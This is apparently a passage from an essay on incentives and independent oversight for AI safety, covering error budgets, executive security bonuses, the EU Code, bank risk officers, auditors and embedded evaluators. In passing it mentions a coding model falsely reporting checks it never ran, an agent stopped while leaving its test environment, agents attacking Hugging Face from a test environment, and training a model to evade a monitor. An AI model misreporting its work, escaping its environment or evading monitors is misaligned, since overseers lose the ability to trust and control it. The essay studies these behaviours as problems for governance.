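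The error budget policy gives developers their own reason to care about reliability, and Thurgood writes that it is not meant as a punishment. When little of the budget is left, developers ask for more testing themselves, because another failure would delay their launch. The effect is similar to that of the joint prize described earlier, under which a researcher had to succeed at two tasks to earn anything, but with an error budget nobody has to judge individuals or promise them money.

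Google acknowledges that the method works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. It also allows a team that has trouble launching to choose a looser target. This can be sensible for a website, because users' internet connections fail between 0.01 and 1 percent of the time, so they would hardly notice if the service were more reliable than that. Connection failures don't reduce the harm done by a model that helps someone build a weapon, so a company would need stronger reasons to loosen a safety target.

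### What could a safety budget count?

A safety budget can work like Google's only if it counts something frequent enough to measure and minor enough to tolerate. The coding model's false reports of having run its checks would be a good choice. Suppose the company allows false reports in 0.1 percent of tasks and examines a random sample of 20,000 tasks each month, so the team's monthly budget is 20 false reports. A model with half the permitted rate would exceed the budget by chance less than once in 500 months, while one with twice the permitted rate would almost never stay within it.

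The same sample would usually miss a danger as rare as the one-in-100,000 answers discussed earlier, so the team could keep launching with its budget intact. A company would also not want to announce how many such answers it considers acceptable each quarter. The team can use a budget to respond to failures after release, but it has to catch harms like these beforehand. For that it needs a release gate, a condition the model must meet before launch, such as passing a test of its safeguards.

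Other events could use up a budget too.

| What uses up the budget | What it would encourage | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| False reports or other minor failures in a random sample of real use | Training that removes common faults | The team trains the model to get past the monitor |
| Days that serious safety findings go unanswered | Quick replies from capability researchers | People close findings without fixing them |
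| Near misses, such as an agent that a safeguard stops while it is leaving its test environment | Attention to dangerous behaviour before it does harm | Staff stop reporting near misses |
| Hours that AI agents run without working monitoring | Reliable monitoring | A weak monitor counts the same as a good one |

Of these incidents, near misses are probably the most informative about serious harm, but they are also the easiest to hide. Users complain about an outage, whereas somebody has to look for a near miss and then admit it. A company could reduce the temptation to hide near misses by making those the team reports count much less against the budget than those others discover.

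Once a team had used up its safety budget, the company would have to restrict further training or internal use as well as public launches. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a team could have used up its budget on a model it had never released. The company would still have to allow the work needed to fix the fault, which would give teams an incentive to describe ordinary improvements as fixes, much as they can present capability work as safety work.

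### Microsoft's security bonuses

Microsoft has made security, which is hard to measure, part of both executive pay and ordinary performance reviews. After serious breaches and a critical report from a US government review board, it announced in *Security above all else* (May 2024) that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave more detail on the terms in June, when he appeared before a committee of Congress. In a letter quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that from July one-third of the individual performance element of each senior leader's bonus would depend only on that person's cybersecurity work. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that the board's compensation committee would judge that work and consider the opinion of an independent third party. The scheme covered 16 people,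 according to Government Technology's *Congress Probes Microsoft on Exchange Breach, Cyber Failures*.

Making security one-third of the individual element gives it little weight in the overall bonus. If the individual element is 30 percent of an executive's bonus, security decides 10 percent. An executive who scores zero on security and 120 percent of target on everything else would still receive 108 percent of her target bonus. A company could prevent this by multiplying the rest of the bonus by the security rating, so that a zero would eliminate it. But this would also expose executives to one committee's mistakes, and the committee might become reluctant to give anyone a low rating.

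For other employees, Microsoft added security as a "core priority" in their reviews with managers. Neowin's *Microsoft now says employees will be graded on their cybersecurity contributions* quotes Smith as saying that cybersecurity would be considered in every employee's annual bonus, while Government Technology reports that the average employee's pay would not be specifically tied to it. Both could be right if managers consider security without giving it a fixed weight. Microsoft also told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another goal, according to an internal memo described in TechSpot's *Microsoft binding employee bonuses, promotions to security performance*.

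At the hearing, Congressman Seth Magaziner recommended that Microsoft also be able to take back the security part of a bonus, because flaws may come to light only years later. An AI company would face the same delay. Such a rule is more practical for 16 executives than for researchers, since a company can hold the head of a division responsible for a flaw even if it can't tell which engineer caused it.

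The first results are hard to interpret. GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) reports that security counted towards executive pay at Microsoft for the first time in the year to June 2025. Chief executive Satya Nadella received a cash bonus of $9.56 million, up from $5.2 million the year before, when he had asked for a reduction. Even if security had determined a third of the bonus, that would have been about 3 percent of his total pay. The board rated his operational performance at almost 152 percent of target, but that overall rating doesn't show how much of it he earned for security.

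Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that 50,000 employees took part in Microsoft's security academy. This shows that Microsoft acted on its announcement, but course attendance doesn't show that attackers now find fewer flaws. Even a clear fall in breaches would not show that the bonuses had caused it, because Microsoft also created a council of senior security officers and appointed deputies for its engineering divisions.

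It is unclear whether any frontier AI company ties pay or promotion to the safety of its models in a comparable way. Microsoft must disclose how it pays its top executives because it is publicly traded, but a private company can keep its bonus terms confidential. OpenAI's planned IPO would probably bring similar disclosures about its leaders, but these would reveal little about its researchers, whose promotions may depend on criteria that no public document describes.

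### What the EU Code says about incentives

Rules could push companies to change their incentives even if their leaders see no need to. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters expected the safety chapter, which covers large-scale ("systemic") risks from the most advanced models, to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

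Under Measure 8.3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The signs it gives as examples of such a culture include "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" who assess and reduce systemic risks, to "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of those risks.

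This wording leaves companies a lot of freedom. Incentives are only one example in a list that also includes leaders explaining the company's safety rules and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The Code doesn't require a safety bonus or limit capability bonuses. The incentives example is also about staff who work on risk, whereas the theory suggests that the pay of capability researchers matters at least as much. A company could give its safety team fixed salaries, reward everyone else for benchmark scores, and still cite several of the listed signs.

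Some other passages are more concrete. Under Measure 8.2, companies will give the people responsible for systemic risks appropriate resources, including computing power. If it had applied to OpenAI in 2023, the Superalignment team could have cited it when asking for chips, though the company could have disputed how many were "appropriate". Measure 8.3 also lists not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and counts demotion and negative evaluations as retaliation. A researcher who takes her concern only to her manager has less to rely on, because the only items on the list that apply to her are open challenge of decisions and company action on internal reports.

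The European Commission (2025) lists the companies that have signed the Code of Practice, but readers can learn little from a signature about how a company pays or promotes people. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, could find out more, because the Code commits signatories to keep records of their main decisions on managing systemic risk and to show them on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying rules. An official who wanted to test a company's claim to a healthy risk culture could start by asking for the criteria it used in its last round of promotions.

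## Who should judge safety work, and to whom should they answer?

A company also has to choose who applies its promotion criteria, and a safety researcher may hesitate to bring bad news to a manager who is responsible for the launch date. The case for independence from such a manager is stronger for people who check whether a model is safe enough to release than for people who do safety research. For the model in the earlier examples, developing a training method that stops it from reporting checks it never ran would be safety research, while deciding whether its false reports are now rare enough for release would be a safety check.

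Other researchers can try out a training method, so they will find out if it fails, no matter who invented it. Its inventor also benefits from working closely with the people who train the model. But most people who rely on a verdict that a model is safe enough can't repeat the work behind it. They need to know whether the reviewer would have said so if the model had been dangerous.

Suppose one in five models is unsafe when it reaches review, and the reviewer approves every safe one. If nobody who wants the launch has power over her career, she also approves 10 percent of the unsafe models by mistake, but if her manager wants the launch, she approves 60 percent of them. Her approval lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20 percent to about 2 percent in the first case, but only to about 13 percent in the second.

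A reviewer who earned a bonus for every release she stopped would not be independent either. She would be like the paid opponents in *Advocates*, and the company would need someone else to weigh her case against the other side's.

### Risk managers in banks

Banks have long had control functions, such as risk management and audit, that check the work of staff who produce revenue. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, set out principles for pay at large financial firms. One of them is that staff in financial and risk control should be independent, have appropriate authority, and receive pay that reflects the importance of their role and does not depend on the business areas they oversee.

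A risk officer who is paid a share of profits can gain by approving a deal that her bank should refuse. In an invented example, a trading desk expects a profit of 100, and its risk officer gets 1 percent of any profit. A trader proposes a deal with a 95 percent chance of earning 10 and a 5 percent chance of losing 300. The bank should refuse, because it would lose 5.5 on average. But the officer would probably gain 0.1, and the most she could lose is her expected bonus of 1, so approving the deal raises her expected pay by 0.045.

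An AI company would find this principle hard to follow if its reviewers owned shares, because a launch can raise their value. It could pay reviewers more in cash instead of shares, but they would then miss out on the gains their colleagues hope for, and the company might struggle to recruit good reviewers.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether banks with stronger risk managers took less risk. They built an index for more than 70 large American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. The index also covered how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured extreme risk as the average return on a company's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading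 days in a year, or about 13 days.

Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower extreme risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by lower extreme risk in the next.

This does not prove that strong risk managers made the banks safer. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, which would make the officer look more effective than they were. Comparing each bank with its own past removes permanent differences between banks, but a board that becomes more cautious could still strengthen risk management and cut risky lending at the same time. A bank that planned to take more risk might also strengthen its risk management first, which would make risk managers look less useful than they were.

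The index also tests only part of the Financial Stability Board's principle. Banks score higher for paying the risk officer well, but a well-paid officer's bonus may still rise with the bank's profits. The study is therefore more direct evidence for giving control staff high standing than for separating their pay from the business.

### Safety staff at NASA

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

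The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. It found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and could not do their own detailed analyses. They attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam but did not raise independent questions. The board recommended a separate technical authority to decide exceptions to engineering requirements. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule.

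Investigators who know a disaster happened can easily overrate the warnings that came before it, and one accident can't show that independent staff would have obtained the pictures. But the investigation shows that attending the meetings isn't enough. A safety reviewer at an AI company may be in a similar position if she has to ask the head of research for the chips to run her tests. Even if she sees every result, she can't investigate one the head would rather leave alone.

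### What AI companies have promised in writing

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

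Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, for which it scored 75 percent. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision on actions such as pausing development, or who could veto them.

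A company that scored zero may still have auditors, because the scores cover written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore. The scores also involve judgement. Still, governance was the area where the median company could improve its score most by copying its rivals. The median governance score was 20 percent, while a framework that combined the best commitments of all twelve companies would score 75 percent.

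The law may discourage a company from making specific safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If a company promises an annual audit by a named date and misses it, the violation is clear. If it says only that it "may consider" an audit, a violation is hard to show. Unless regulators also set minimum standards, the fines could make the more careful company easier to punish.

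### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board of directors rather than to the managers they examine. Most listed companies and banks have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI companies adopt the same arrangement, and distinguishes three things auditors could examine.

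| Level of audit | What the auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities; whether safeguards work | Fast | High |
| Systems around the model | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Release gates, who can overrule them, how staff raise concerns | Slowly | Low |

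For the model that reports checks it never ran, a model audit would measure the false reports again. A systems audit would examine whether the company's monitoring could have caught them. A governance audit would establish who knew about them before the launch and who decided to go ahead. Systems and governance audits require less knowledge of how to train a model, so auditors from other industries could do much of that work.

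Gomez and colleagues think a mixed team could work well, with a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside. The insiders could handle the most secret material while the outsiders added independence. A company that used only its own staff would worry less about leaks but more about the auditors' independence.

The board also has to be willing to act on what it hears. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Schuett that questions whether auditors can stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. If the founder dominates the board, auditors who report to it still answer to the person most committed to the launch.

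### Auditors from outside

An outside auditor risks less than an insider when she annoys a company's leaders, and people outside the company have more reason to believe her. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for auditors who can see confidential material and publish conclusions that the public can rely on. Brundage formerly led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The audits they propose would cover a whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and divides its compute, and would draw on interviews with staff.

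Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best of what companies allow today. The second requires wider access and less reliance on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

An outside auditor may still depend on the company she audits for her next contract. Even honest auditors can give a biased picture if the company picks them. Suppose four auditors would estimate a model's failure rate at 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent. If the company can guess which is the most lenient, it can hire that one and get an estimate of 2 percent, though the average is 5. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry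 jobs. They also want new ways to pay auditors, a separate body to oversee them, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same access as an employee. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since carried out these pledges quite differently.

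OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It also tried a closer arrangement that summer, when METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They worked from 21 July to 11 August and found several new weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to say if it had.

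Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to having inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks.

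OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The details in the table come from Reuters, Boise State Public Radio and thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

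| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed subject for each, such as METR's study of one large training run |
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months from Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Apollo can talk freely only to approved employees and must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
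| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly question narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |

Apollo's terms show how hard it can be to publish what employees say. When an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

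Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

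The four agreements also mix safety research with checking. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. This could be very useful, but is closer to research than to an audit. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Transluce may come closer to doing so in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

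Anthropic's terms are better for METR than for its other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they worried about exposing trade secrets. Even when a company can't veto a report, an evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften her criticism.

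### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on employees who will talk to them, so OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026 matters to evaluators as well as to the three people dismissed. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. The researchers deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni claimed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term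 interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

Each of them reports hearing a different reason. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details and nothing in writing, The Indian Express reports. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it cited her access to an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

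OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It says its policies are clear, but the researchers say in their letter that the company was still writing some of them during the Hugging Face investigation. It is also not known whether OpenAI would have dismissed a capability researcher for the same conduct. An independent person who read the investigation's files could compare the cases and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential details.

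The earlier cases that some people have pointed to are weak evidence of what happened in this one. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two members of its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner has said that the stated reason was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board. But a company with valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people who really did mishandle them, and safety staff who work with outsiders have more opportunities to do so.

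In their open letter, the fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise about outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with these requests, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would probably have said so whether or not it meant it.

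The three also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. The November list of employees who may speak freely to Apollo is such a rule, and staff on the list have less reason to worry. Other staff know that OpenAI will learn of any substantive conversation they have with Apollo, so an employee who had noticed something embarrassing to her manager might decide to say nothing.

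Whatever happened in this case, Korbak had a conflict of interest from the start, because he was helping outsiders investigate a company that set his pay and could dismiss him. A company could reduce this conflict by requiring board approval to dismiss anyone who works with outside evaluators, and by letting the evaluators give evidence to the board first. It could still dismiss someone who leaked secrets, but an executive whose work was under investigation could not make that decision alone.

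### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches during his three and a half years at the company, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

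He objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thinks advanced AI needs precautions more like those of nuclear power and aviation. Mint quotes the two changes he considers urgent: AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need to learn how to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

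OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. This partly addresses his first point, since evaluators bring outside expertise, but the four OpenAI chose specialise in AI rather than nuclear power or aviation.

Robinson knew OpenAI's safety reports unusually well, so his view deserves attention, but the published passages judge the company's culture as a whole and do not name a launch that it should have stopped. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a similar accusation in a lawsuit. ITPro reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. The lawsuit may produce internal records that let outsiders test both men's claims.

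### Do independent reviewers know enough?

A reviewer from outside the team may misunderstand what she sees. Suppose 100 models come up for review and 20 are unsafe. As before, a reviewer under pressure approves 12 of the unsafe ones and an independent reviewer approves 2. But the independent reviewer knows less about the models, so she also delays 8 of the 80 safe ones. Stopping 10 more unsafe releases is worth those 8 delays if an unsafe release does more harm than a delay, which may not be true for a minor feature.

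The summer pilot at OpenAI is some evidence that outsiders can learn enough to be useful. In three weeks, two people with access to the company's code, documents and some of its technical staff found weaknesses it had not known about. The pilot also suggests that access matters a great deal, so restricting whom assessors can talk to could seriously weaken their assessments.

Even with full access, a small group can't read everything. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks have teams of resident inspectors. Suppose the evaluators read one in 20 incident reports, chosen at random. They have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one report of a fault that has led to 20 reports, but only a 5 percent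 chance if the fault has led to a single report. A small team can therefore judge how a company handles common problems, but it needs employees to point out the rare ones.

### Do their findings come too late?

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would miss most launches, and even a prompt audit may describe a model that the company has since replaced. METR published its outside review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, more than two months later, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November.

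Embedded evaluators, as in Anthropic's arrangement, can start earlier than reviewers of a finished report because they see a model while the company is still training it. Auditors can also examine slow-changing matters, such as who can overrule a release gate, long before a launch. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings about the model itself should expire automatically when the facts they relied on change. A company could then no longer present an old audit result as current after retraining the model.

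Neither approach helps if the company won't wait for the review to finish. If a reviewer needs ten days to run AI agents on long tasks and the launch is in six, she can only report that she did not finish. Her report will delay the launch only if the company's release rules require a finished review.

### Do they become a formality?

NASA's safety staff attended the right meetings but didn't change what managers did, and the same could happen with an AI company's reviewers. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". A reviewer who has approved 50 launches in a row may have seen 50 safe models or may have stopped checking, and her record alone won't show which.

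Planted faults would show whether the reviewer was still looking for problems. Someone outside the launch team would have to plant them, and the company would have to remove them before release.

Some evidence also suggests that outside reviews change what companies write. After its first review of the February report, METR (2026) published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. This suggests Anthropic responded to the criticism, though rewriting a report is easier than delaying a model. OpenAI's repairs after the summer pilot would be stronger evidence if the evaluators had been able to test them.

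The terms Reuters describes at Anthropic cover access and publication but not the power to stop a release. METR can embarrass the company, which may be enough when customers or officials pay attention. It is less likely to be enough when a finding is technical and a rival has just launched a better model. Someone inside the company, such as a board committee, would then have to be willing and able to hold the release until the team had fixed the problem.
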